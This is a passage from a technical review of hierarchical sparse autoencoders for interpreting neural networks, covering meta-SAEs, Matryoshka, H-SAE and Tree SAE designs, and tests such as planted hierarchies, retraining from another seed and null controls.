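A split feature still contains the general direction, so we can look for general concepts in the dictionary itself. In the punctuation example, if each mark's own part is as long as the shared part, any two of the three directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A meta-SAE is a second SAE that uses the decoder directions of the first as its data:

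$$d_j \approx \sum_m u_{jm}\, e_m,$$

where $e_m$ is the direction of meta-feature $m$ and most of the weights $u_{jm}$ are zero. Its loss is the usual reconstruction error under a limit on the number of active meta-features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) introduced meta-SAEs to test whether SAE features are the smallest units of meaning, and found that many are not. For example, a feature for Einstein decomposed into meta-features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The first SAE, trained on GPT-2 small, had 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-features, with an average of four active for each feature direction in the first SAE.

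The meta-features often resemble the features of a smaller SAE trained on the same network. This fits what Leask and colleagues found with their other method, stitching, in which they moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of the moved features added new information, while others could replace features the smaller SAE already had. According to Bussmann and colleagues, only about a third of the features in an SAE of twice the size represent new concepts.

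Meta-features don't always correspond to sensible concepts. The most common one was active on 2% of the features but had no clear meaning. In an informal test on facts about cities, a meta-feature for words ending in an "-us" sound helped make GPT-2 treat Tokyo as a city in France.

A meta-SAE is trained only on feature directions, one per feature, so it has no information about when each feature is active. Features for commas and full stops have similar directions, but no token is both a comma and a full stop. A meta-feature for "punctuation" therefore groups alternatives, while another might group features that usually occur together, and nothing in the meta-SAE distinguishes the two cases.

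Similar feature directions may not indicate a hierarchy. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers a quantity that varies continuously around a circle. An SAE can cover the circle with 4, 8 or 24 features, each active on its own arc. With 24 features, neighbours would have similar directions and a meta-SAE could group them, but the groups would be arbitrary sections of the circle.

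### Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct from coarse to fine

Matryoshka SAEs change how the first dictionary is trained. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The features have a fixed order, and the SAE must reconstruct the vector from several prefixes, meaning the first $m$ features for several values of $m$. Apart from a small term that revives unused features, the loss is

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal M} \Big\|x - b - \sum_{j \le m} z_{1,j}\, d_j\Big\|^2.$$

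Early features take part in every reconstruction, so they have to be widely useful. Later ones can be more specific.

We can use the earlier example to check whether this prevents absorption. We put the general feature in a short prefix and the "Lily" feature only in the full dictionary, and add a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature. The losses for representing "Lily" are then as follows.

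| Active on "Lily" | Plain SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| General feature only | $1 + \lambda$ | $2 + \lambda$ |
| General feature and $l$ | $2\lambda$ | $1 + 2\lambda$ |
| $(g+l)/\sqrt2$ only (absorption) | $\lambda$ | $2 + \lambda$ |

In the plain SAE, absorption gives a lower loss than using both features for any value of $\lambda$. In the Matryoshka SAE, absorption leaves the short prefix with nothing to represent "Lily", which adds an error of 2, while using both features adds an error of 1. Using both gives the lowest loss if $\lambda$ is below 1. Above that, the loss from absorption is no lower than the loss from leaving out the "Lily" feature.

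However, this protection works only if a prefix ends between the general feature and the specific one. If the shortest prefix contains both, the calculation is the same as for a plain SAE, except for how many times the error is counted. Bussmann and colleagues tried choosing the prefixes at random for each batch, which would eventually separate any two features, but fixed prefixes scored slightly better on a large language model.

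The first test used artificial data whose features formed a tree, with child features present only when their parents were. A plain SAE with the correct number of features showed absorption, meaning that the parent feature was inactive when a child was active. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions almost exactly and kept the parents active. On the children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue", and also a feature for female names that was still active on names with their own features.

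The largest test used Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, and a dictionary of 65,536 features with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Compared with standard SAEs that also averaged 40 active features, the Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption and fewer overlapping directions, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. It also did better on tests that involved finding a concept from a few features or removing a chosen concept. As dictionaries grew, its scores on such tasks often held steady or improved, while those of other SAEs got worse.

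These results suggest that a plain SAE lacks some general features partly because of its training objective, and that a different objective can restore them. But a Matryoshka SAE orders features by how much they help a coarse reconstruction, and has no connections between them to record that "Lily" is a female name. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same general features will reappear at other sparsity levels or in another training run.

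*Matching pursuit* is another way to work from coarse to fine. It selects the feature that best matches the vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) applies it to SAEs. The order of selection depends on the input, so the hierarchy isn't fixed in advance.

### H-SAE gives each general feature its own dictionary

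Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the connections into the autoencoder. Their design, H-SAE, is based on earlier evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The differences between breeds occupy only a few dimensions.

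An H-SAE has an ordinary TopK SAE at the top. Each of its features $j$ also has a small SAE of its own, which works in a space of four or eight dimensions:

$$\hat x = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k}\Big(z_{2,j}\, d_j + U_j\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j x)\Big).$$

The matrix $V_j$ projects the vector into the small space and $U_j$ maps the result back. The small SAE runs only if feature $j$ is active, and it selects only one of its own features. For example, if "dog" is active, the model selects one breed. This exclusive choice is like the POOL operation in the compositional network from an earlier section, and it suits general categories with special cases.

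The loss includes a second reconstruction error for the top level alone:

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + 0.1\,\|x - \hat x^{\text{top}}\|^2,$$

where $\hat x^{\text{top}}$ leaves out the small dictionaries. Without this term, a top feature could act only as a switch for its dictionary. Muchane and colleagues also add small penalties for activity and for overlap between top features, but they don't consider these essential.

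The H-SAEs were trained on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages, and compared with TopK SAEs. An H-SAE with 64 specific features per top feature reconstructed the activations about as well as a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation. H-SAEs also had less absorption, and it grew more slowly with dictionary size. The standard test for absorption is to look for words that begin with a given letter but whose first-letter information comes from something other than the main feature for that letter.

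The reconstruction comparison isn't entirely even, because both models select 32 top features, but each of those in the H-SAE can add a specific feature, for a total of up to 64. Some of the improvement may come from the extra active features rather than from arranging them in a hierarchy.

A test with translations is more informative about the top features. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active features at the last token. English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and about 3.1 in the standard SAE. The H-SAE had 14% fewer unshared features for this pair and up to 20% fewer for the others. Its top features therefore depended less on the language, though the differences between languages may have moved into the small dictionaries instead of disappearing.

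The learned groups often make sense. One top feature for marriage had specific features for divorce, engagement and marriage itself, and another for the San Francisco Bay Area had a specific feature for Stanford. These aren't special cases of a general kind, although the architecture treats them that way, because marriage and divorce are related events and Stanford is a place within the Bay Area. A top feature for airports had specific features for American airports, the size of an airport and the word "airport", which don't exclude one another.

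The gate prevents a specific feature from absorbing its parent, because the feature can't be active unless the parent is. But the top level is still a plain SAE, so one top-level feature can absorb part of another.

### Activation coverage can find false parents

Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs contain no connections, so researchers have to look for parents and children afterwards. They usually measure activation coverage, the share of a child's activations on which the supposed parent is also active:

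$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which parent and child are both active}}{\text{number of tokens on which the child is active}}.$$

A true parent should have coverage near 100%, since every poodle is a dog. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that a false parent can also meet this condition.

Their clearest example is a feature that was active mainly on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". Activation coverage identified three children. Two were special cases of time, including one active on "Monday". The third was active on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", where the supposed parent was only weakly active. Coverage counts any activity above zero, so it treated these weak responses like strong ones.

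Very common features cause a related problem. One feature was active on 20% of tokens and had no recognisable meaning, but most interpretable features had perfect coverage with it, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The features were therefore dependent, although they had no concept in common.

Both examples come from Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, whose gates can force perfect coverage between a parent and an unrelated child. But they also found an unrelated pair with 98% coverage in a Matryoshka SAE.

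They therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognise the tokens on which the child is active, and take its weights as the direction $d^*$ of the child's concept. The score for a pair is

$$\min\left(d^* \cdot d_{\text{child}},\; d^* \cdot d_{\text{parent}}\right).$$

The score is high only if the directions of both features point towards the child's concept. The two time-related children had high scores, and the political feature scored much lower.

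This condition isn't sufficient alone either. A feature for number prefixes, active on "Mon" and "Poly", matched the "Monday" probe better than the true parent did. It shares some spelling with "Monday" but doesn't cover the cases where "Monday" is active. Similarly, in the earlier calculation of absorption, the general feature and the absorbing "Lily" feature still have similar directions, but they are never active together, so their coverage is zero.

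The probe could also reject a true parent. In the same example, a perfect probe for "Lily" needs to measure only $l$, because $g$ doesn't distinguish "Lily" from other female words, so the general feature would score zero. Real activations are noisier, and in the examples Cao and colleagues show, true parents do match their children's probes. But the score partly depends on which tokens the probe has to tell apart.

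### Tree SAE

A Tree SAE assigns each feature a single parent at a more general level, or no parent at all, and a child can be active only when its parent is:

$$\tilde z_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if feature } i \text{ has no parent, or its parent is active,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rule applies from the top down. If a feature for animals is off, those for dogs and poodles below it are off too.

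The gate guarantees coverage but not a shared meaning, so the loss also asks for a good reconstruction at every level. If $\hat x_l$ is the contribution of level $l$, with $L$ the most general level, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big\|x - b - \sum_{t=l}^{L}\hat x_t\Big\|^2.$$

This loss has the same form as the Matryoshka loss with fixed prefixes, and a further term revives unused features. The example of "Lily" shows how the loss affects the choice of parent. Suppose an unrelated feature is weakly active on "Lily" and opens the gate for a child with the direction $(g+l)/\sqrt2$. The full reconstruction can be almost perfect, so a loss with only that term would barely penalize this parent. The multi-level loss adds an error of almost 2 at the top level, compared with 1 for the true parent $g$. Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified model with two features.

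A fixed tree would waste many features, since a child with a rarely active parent is hardly ever trained. The algorithm therefore reassigns children that have been inactive for ten million tokens. Each possible parent has a capacity $C_p$, the total loss on the tokens for which that parent was active. A parent has a high capacity if it's active often or reconstructs its tokens badly. The algorithm then chooses the number of children $k_p$ for each parent to make the smallest value of $C_p / k_p$ as large as possible, so that every child has a reasonable amount of error to reduce.

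It can do this by assigning each child in turn to the parent with the highest $C_p/(k_p+1)$. For example, with four children and three parents of capacities 12, 6 and 3, the first parent receives three children, the second receives one and the third receives none. The smallest ratio of capacity to number of children is 4.

Reassignment starts after 3,000 training steps and repeats at growing intervals. Halfway through training, any children that are still inactive lose their parent and can activate freely. In one four-level model, almost no features were inactive after 40,000 steps, whereas without reassignment 8% of the features at one level remained inactive.

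The capacity measures where the SAE needs more features, but not which concepts belong together. Each child feature is assigned to a parent before it learns its meaning, which the gate and the loss then guide. This may explain unrelated pairs such as "time" and "Republican". Each feature also has only one parent, so "Lily" can't be below both "female names" and "flowers".

### Results for Tree SAEs

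Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from layer 5 of GPT-2 small. The two-level version had 6,144 general and 18,432 specific features. The other version had 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752 features at its four levels, from most general to most specific. They compared both versions with TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, and gave each level of a Tree SAE about as many active features as the corresponding level of a Matryoshka SAE.

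The main test counted valid parent-child pairs. Cao and colleagues chose 100 parents from each SAE, found their supposed children, and trained a probe for every child. A pair passed if both features' directions were among the five feature directions that best matched the probe. Cao and colleagues had already used coverage to select the pairs, so any pair that passed met both conditions.

| Measure | Result |
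|---|---|
| Valid parent–child pairs | Tree SAEs had substantially more than any other SAE |
| Absorption and splitting | Tree and Matryoshka SAEs were similar, and both did better than TopK; matching pursuit did worse than TopK |
| Overlap between features | Matryoshka SAEs had slightly less than Tree SAEs, and both had much less than the others |
| Reconstruction | Matching pursuit was best, followed by Tree SAEs, which clearly beat TopK and Matryoshka SAEs |
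| Ease of interpretation, as rated by a language model | Tree and Matryoshka SAEs were similar; matching pursuit was worst |

The result on pairs is good evidence that the method produces what its designers intended, but it isn't a neutral test, since the gate enforces coverage and the loss encourages the reconstruction condition. More notably, Tree SAEs also did best when Cao and colleagues ignored the tree and found the pairs from the features' activity, as they had to do for the other SAEs. The tree's own connections were slightly more accurate than pairs found this way.

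The reconstruction result is surprising because a gate rules out many combinations of features, though the gate also adds a nonlinear step that a plain encoder lacks, which may help. With matching pursuit, the best reconstruction came with more absorption and less interpretable features, so reconstruction is again a poor guide to whether a dictionary has useful concepts.

Tree SAEs had less absorption and splitting than Matryoshka SAEs with about 6,000 features, but similar amounts with 49,000. Tree SAEs still found more valid pairs at the larger size.

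Cao and colleagues report that children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, and take this as evidence that the children cover different cases. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because in the sparsest two-level model only about six of the 18,432 specific features were active on each token. Some of the trees they show are still convincing, including one that separates company names from a more general feature and then divides them further.

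The paper reports that some pairs in the trees still fail the reconstruction condition, and that the rigid structure leaves more features unused than in other SAEs. It suggests a softer gate might help.

### Priors over which features are active

Some methods replace the independent prior itself. Most of these model dependence between values of the same feature at different positions, rather than between different features at the same position. *Priors in Time* (2025) proves that four common kinds of SAE, including TopK and BatchTopK, treat the tokens of a text as independent. Shuffling the tokens' activation vectors would not change the training loss, even though a topic continues from one word to the next.

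*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from a model in which people produce language from global latent variables, like the speaker's intention, and local ones, like the requirements of grammar at a particular word. It assumes that the network's activation vector contains both and tries to recover them as separate features. The resulting hierarchy orders features by how much of a text they apply to, which is closer to the scopes of condensation than to a hierarchy of general and specific kinds.

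Mencattini and colleagues do something similar for images. Their Spatial-SAE divides the activity at each patch into a smooth part and a local part. The smooth part pays a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\|s_i - s_j\|^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the smooth activity at patch $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is positive for neighbouring patches. A feature for grass therefore costs less if it covers a whole lawn than if it has gaps. The local part has the opposite preference and can represent edges and small objects.

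On artificial data with known concepts, Spatial-SAEs recovered the concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 settings. The test favoured Spatial-SAEs because the data had the same smooth and local structure as the model. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, the features matched objects and regions more closely, but the reconstruction lost some fine detail.

*Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) describes a prior that does connect different features. It adds a term to the usual sparsity penalty:

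$$\sum_j \lambda_j |z_{1,j}| + \tfrac12\, z_1^\top M z_1.$$

A negative entry in the learned matrix $M$ lowers the penalty for two features being active together, and a positive entry raises it. The model describes images rather than a network's activations, but an SAE could use the same prior. In the "Lily" example, an entry of $-0.59\lambda$ between the general feature and $l$ would exactly cancel the reduction in penalty from absorption.

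Like the energy-based prior in an earlier section, this one has no upper unit for the concept that the features share.

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines a TopK SAE with the random sampling and KL term of a VAE. This makes the prior an explicit part of the model but doesn't add a hierarchy.

### What the upper level explains

The methods in this section use a higher level to explain three different things.

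| What the upper level explains | Methods | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which features are active together | Spatial-SAE (for the same feature in neighbouring patches); the learned matrix $M$ | A unit for the shared concept |
| Which directions look alike | Meta-SAEs | Whether similar features occur together or exclude one another |
| Most of the vector, leaving the details to lower levels | Matryoshka, matching pursuit, H-SAE and Tree SAE | How likely each detail is, given the general feature |

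Only the first fits the earlier sections' sense of a higher layer explaining the one below. Kong, Xie and colleagues used the activity of Stable Diffusion features to connect them into graphs, so those graphs also belong with the first.

H-SAE and Tree SAE come close to defining a probability model over features. Their gates give a child feature zero probability of being active when its parent is off, but they would also need to specify each child's probability of being active when its parent is on. In the "Lily" example, encoding which features are on takes 1.008 bits per token under an independent prior. It takes 0.884 bits under a prior in which "Lily" can be active only when the general feature is, and is active a quarter of that time. The saving of 0.124 bits equals the features' total correlation. Modeling dependence between top features would require a further layer.

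A Matryoshka SAE would first need connections from general features to specific ones, and then the same probabilities. A meta-SAE needs a larger change. Its meta-features would have to become latent variables with a value for each token, and the weights $u_{jm}$ would have to set how likely each feature is to be active, just as the weights between super-topics and topics set how likely each topic is in a topic model. Fitting the model to real feature activity would then show which similarities matter. For instance, a meta-feature for large cities might make the Paris and Tokyo features more likely to be active in the same passage, but not on the same token.

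A learned prior alone would not prevent absorption, however. After absorption, the code still takes 0.884 bits under a prior that treats the two features as mutually exclusive. The codes before and after absorption contain the same information, so a sufficiently flexible prior describes both equally well. Such a prior removes the incentive to absorb but does not favor keeping the general feature intact. The multi-level loss does, because gaps in the general feature make the coarse reconstruction worse. A hierarchical SAE would therefore benefit from both a multi-level loss to preserve general features and a learned prior to test whether they predict the specific ones.

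## Tests that separate meaningful hierarchies from arbitrary ones

A hierarchical SAE's arrangement of features can be arbitrary even if its general features predict its specific ones, because many arrangements can fit the same activations. Choosing between them requires evidence beyond the fit. Researchers can generate data from a known hierarchy and check whether a method recovers it. They can also retrain from a different random start, run the method where there should be no meaningful hierarchy to find, ask people to judge the result, or change a unit and observe the effects.

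### Planted hierarchies

Researchers who generate their own data know the hierarchy that produced it and can score a method against it. The images of bars used to test the wake-sleep algorithm are a small example. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more general one, the Random Hierarchy Model.

The model generates strings of symbols from $L$ hidden layers, with a vocabulary of $v$ symbols at each level. Each symbol in a layer expands into $s$ symbols in the layer below, in one of $m$ equally likely ways. These rules are random but fixed for the whole dataset. The $m$ expansions of a symbol are called synonyms. No two symbols share an expansion, so anyone who knows the rules can work out every hidden symbol from the data. For classification, the task is to predict $z_L$ from the string, where $z_L$ is the class label and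 has $n_c$ possible values.

One rule sets all of a symbol's children together, so they can stay dependent even when their parent is known. With four rules and two children, the remaining total correlation can reach 2 bits. The layers are therefore not factorised, which makes the model more like the bicycle than the clinic.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks on this task and found that they needed about $n_c m^L$ examples. With three levels, two children per symbol and $n_c = m = 8$, that is about 4,100 of the 16.8 million possible strings. To see what the networks had learned, they replaced groups of symbols with synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed. The second layer's activity did not depend on the choice between synonyms for a $z_1$ symbol, and the third layer's did not depend on the choice for a $z_2$ symbol. Both invariances appeared at the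 same number of training examples, so the classifier learned all the levels together.

A counting argument explains this number of examples. For any given label, synonyms occur equally often, so a network can group them once it can measure those frequencies. The true differences in frequency between non-synonyms have a relative size of about $\sqrt{vm/m^L}$, and the random error from $P$ examples is about $\sqrt{n_c vm/P}$. The two are equal when $P = n_c m^L$. Once the network has merged the lowest-level synonyms, the remaining problem has $L-1$ levels and needs fewer examples than the network already has, which would explain why it learns the other levels immediately.

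The argument also implies that learning should fail when no single group of symbols gives any information about the label. Cagnetta and colleagues changed the rules to create this case while keeping the hierarchy, and the networks did little better than guessing even after training on over 90% of all possible strings. Trained networks thus recover a planted hierarchy when simple correlations reveal it, but can miss one that appears only in combinations of many symbols.

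### The order in which levels appear

Diffusion models learn the same kind of data from the bottom up. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) generated 1,024 strings from each trained model and counted how many obeyed the rules at each level. Models trained on few examples produced strings that were correct locally but made no sense as a whole. With more training examples, the strings also obeyed the higher-level rules.

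A diffusion model has no label to predict, so it must learn from the correlations between symbols, which are weaker when the symbols' common ancestor is higher in the hierarchy. By the same comparison of signal and noise, the lowest rules need about $vm$ examples, and the rules at each higher level $l$ need about $vm^{l+1}$. The table applies these formulas to a hierarchy with $L=4$, $v=6$, $m=4$ and $s=2$.

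| Rules | Formula | Approximate number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| From $z_1$ to the data | $vm$ | 24 |
| From $z_2$ to $z_1$ | $vm^3$ | 384 |
| From $z_3$ to $z_2$ | $vm^4$ | 1,536 |
| From $z_4$ to $z_3$ | $vm^5$ | 6,144 |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the growth from level to level is meaningful. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) uses these settings and reports that 20,000 of the roughly 6.4 billion possible strings are enough for a model to generalise. According to *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), the number of training steps needed for each level grows in proportion to the number of examples.

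Favero and colleagues found that models trained on real data learn in a similar order. A text model trained on about 100 million tokens produced unrelated words. After a billion tokens it assembled words correctly over short stretches, and after ten billion its text stayed coherent over longer ones. In a model trained on small photographs, local features came to resemble those of real images before global features did. A hierarchy would produce this order, but real data have no known tree to compare with. Any data whose long-range correlations are weaker than their short-range ones might be learned in this order, whether or not a hierarchy generated them.

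Networks do not learn every planted hierarchy in stages. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) trained transformers to predict the last of four symbols generated by two hidden levels. A single setting controlled how many rules each level effectively used. With many rules, the network first learned to use the neighbouring symbol, which has the same parent as the last one, and began to use the other two only after roughly a thousand times as much training. With few rules, it learned to use all three at once.

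With many rules, the first stage took time proportional to the vocabulary size $V$, and the second took time proportional to $V^3$. With few rules, all of the learning took time proportional to $\sqrt{V}$. The absence of separate stages in training is therefore not evidence against a hierarchy.

Passing a test with planted variables doesn't show that a network represents those variables. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that each layer of a deep convolutional network can learn proxies for the true rules that are sufficient for the task. The basic random hierarchy model also gives every string the same tree, so the network doesn't have to infer which symbols belong together. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) mixes rules that produce two symbols with rules that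 produce three, so the network does have to infer the grouping.

### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created artificial activation vectors from 16,384 known features. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and at most one sibling can be active at a time. They trained SAEs with only 4,096 features because they expect SAEs for real language models to have too few features as well. They matched each SAE feature to the most similar true feature and measured how well the activity of one predicted that of the other.

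Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.97 on the most frequent features, so the vectors contained information that the SAEs missed. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' reconstruction improved further but their feature recovery got worse.

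A much smaller test in *From Flat to Hierarchical* favoured matching pursuit. The paper planted twenty concepts in two levels. Matching pursuit recovered both the tree and the relations between siblings unless the siblings interfered strongly, while Matryoshka SAEs kept the tree but distorted the siblings. Which method performs better therefore depends on what the researchers plant.

Recovering features is difficult even without a hierarchy. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 independent features, some active much more often than others, and trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features each. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the planted features, and the other three, including Matryoshka, recovered 7% to 9%. The SAEs found almost none of the rarer features, so a hierarchy built from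 their dictionaries would be missing nearly all of them.

*SynthSAEBench* has 10,752 parent–child pairs in its trees, but it scores only the features, not the links between them. An SAE could recover many features and connect them wrongly without lowering its score. A fuller test would first match the features, then count how many of the learned links join a true parent to its true child. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses planted data to test the benchmarks themselves, by checking whether common SAE scores rise when an SAE is closer to the truth.

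### Repetition from another random start

A method that finds real structure should find the same structure when it is run again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs of 32,768 features on the activations of Pythia-160m. They trained both on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so the SAEs differed only in their random starting weights.

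The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose also trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training made the SAEs more alike, while larger dictionaries and more active features made them less alike. SAEs with the original penalty on activity were more stable than TopK SAEs.

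Links between features should be harder to reproduce than the features themselves, because a link can reappear in a second SAE only if both its features do. If parents and children reappear independently at the rates above, both features would reappear for about 18% of links in Pythia and 9% in Llama. The figures could be higher if parents are more stable than other features. But even when both features reappear, the second SAE might not link them. Paulo and Belrose compared only features, but researchers could extend the comparison by using the matched features to translate each link into the second SAE. They could then count how many translated links exist there and do the same for shuffled links as a baseline.

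A unit that does not reappear after retraining may still be meaningful. Some of the unshared features were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Two SAEs can also divide the same information differently. For example, several dictionaries covered a continuous circle equally well. If the theory of natural latents is right, the concepts most likely to reappear are those that can be inferred separately from many different parts of the data.

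A unit that reappears across runs may also be an artefact, because the same method can repeat the same mistake. For example, if the sparsity penalty favours absorption, every run would show it. The runs must also start from different random seeds. Every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose therefore suspect that the shared seed explains why an earlier study could match features between neighbouring layers.

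### Controls with nothing to find

A null control applies the same method to a case that lacks the structure of interest. If the results look just as good there, the original results aren't evidence of that structure.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automatic scoring method rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. One likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which words it received, so features can match words or groups of words. A readable feature may therefore describe the text rather than anything the network learned.

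Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and made parts of the SAE random. One baseline had fixed random decoder directions, and another had fixed random encoder weights. In a third, the decoder directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

In one test, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, described each feature from the passages that activated it most, then used only the description to pick out activating passages. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. Fully trained BatchTopK SAEs averaged 0.90, and those with restricted directions averaged 0.88. In another test, a classifier used a single feature to recognise a concept such as a positive review. Here the SAE with fixed random directions matched the trained one, at 0.70. A large dictionary makes it easier to find such a feature by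 chance. Among 73,728 features, a match with a probability of one in ten thousand should occur about seven times.

These results show that the scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has found the network's own features, but they don't show that the SAE learned nothing. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, so the third baseline isn't very random. Reconstructions from the fully fixed baselines explained 58% to 60% of the variance in activations, compared with 85% for a trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

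Null controls matter most for methods that always return a hierarchy. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, organised 36,864 features from a small language model into a map with several levels. They had another model write a description of each feature, then placed features with similar descriptions close together. The map helped them find groups such as punctuation marks, and rare features within those groups. But shuffling the descriptions among the features would have produced the same map, with different feature numbers on its points. Its levels reflect similarities between descriptions, so they are not evidence of a hierarchy in the network.

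Zhang, Yuan and colleagues looked for parent–child structure in the directions of SAEs for Pythia-160m by comparing real families of concepts with families whose siblings they had assigned at random. The correlations in the real families fell outside the range that the random ones produced. In the middle layers, the relevant parent direction was the family's average, while in layer 11 it was the direction in which the family varied most. This is evidence that the SAE dictionaries contain some family structure. But allowing two definitions of a parent gives two chances of finding one, so the test would be stronger with the definition fixed in advance.

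The right control depends on how the method builds its links. For links based on activation coverage, researchers can shuffle each feature's activity independently across tokens, which keeps its frequency but removes its dependence on other features. A Tree SAE would need a different control, because its gates guarantee full coverage whatever the data contain. Researchers could retrain it with fixed, random parents and check whether the learned tree has better reconstruction or more valid pairs than the random one.

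### Human judgement

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two tests of whether people can make sense of a topic model. One is word intrusion, in which a person tries to find the intruder among six shuffled words: the five most probable words in a topic and one that is unlikely in that topic but common in another. For example, "apple" is easy to spot among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". If the five topic words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and they find the intruder about 17% of the time.

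The topic intrusion test checks how well the model assigns topics to documents. A person reads an extract from a document and sees four topics. The model gives three of them a high weight in that document and the other a low weight, and the person has to pick out the low-weight topic.

Chang and colleagues compared three topic models on newspaper and Wikipedia articles, each with 50, 100 or 150 topics. The correlated topic model, which extends latent Dirichlet allocation by letting topics vary together, usually predicted unseen text best, but people tended to find its topics less coherent. This matters for hierarchies because a layer above the topics also lets them vary together. However, the models had only one layer of topics, and the tests didn't measure whether the relations between topics made sense.

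Asking people to judge topics is slow, so researchers often use automatic scores based on how often a topic's words occur together. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, found that one model can score higher than another even when people see no clear difference between them. Language models may be better substitutes for human judges. Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, reported that language models' ratings agreed with people's more closely than the older scores did.

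A judge's score measures how easy a unit is to describe, but not whether another training run would produce it or whether the network uses it. Agreement with people therefore doesn't solve the problem that the null controls revealed. When Korznikov and colleagues read the passages that activated their partly random features, they also found clear concepts, such as expressions of future events and deadlines. The unshared feature for Supreme Court citations scored 0.87, although its closest partner in the other SAE was almost unrelated.

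In an intrusion test adapted to hierarchies, a judge could see a parent, three of its children and one child of another parent, and try to find the one that doesn't belong. This would catch the political feature that Cao and colleagues found under "time". It would miss some errors, because people also accept things that merely occur together. Many judges would leave atheism under Christianity in the discussion-group network, since the two subjects are related. To separate the three kinds of hierarchy, judges would have to say whether each child is a kind of its parent, a part of it or something that often accompanies it.

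### Intervention

A hierarchy predicts the effects of changing one of its units. Smoking can cause both lung cancer and bronchitis, so learning that a patient has lung cancer makes bronchitis more likely, but causing lung cancer by some other means should not. Interventions can therefore reveal the direction of a link when observations alone can't.

Generative models allow this test directly, because researchers can set an upper unit and sample everything below it. SAE features are harder to test because the encoder calculates them all from the same activation vector, so a parent feature doesn't cause its child's activity. Researchers can change the vector and look at later layers or the output. To move feature $j$ from its current activity $z_{1,j}$ to a chosen value $\tau$, they replace $x$ with

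$$x' = x + (\tau - z_{1,j})\,d_j.$$

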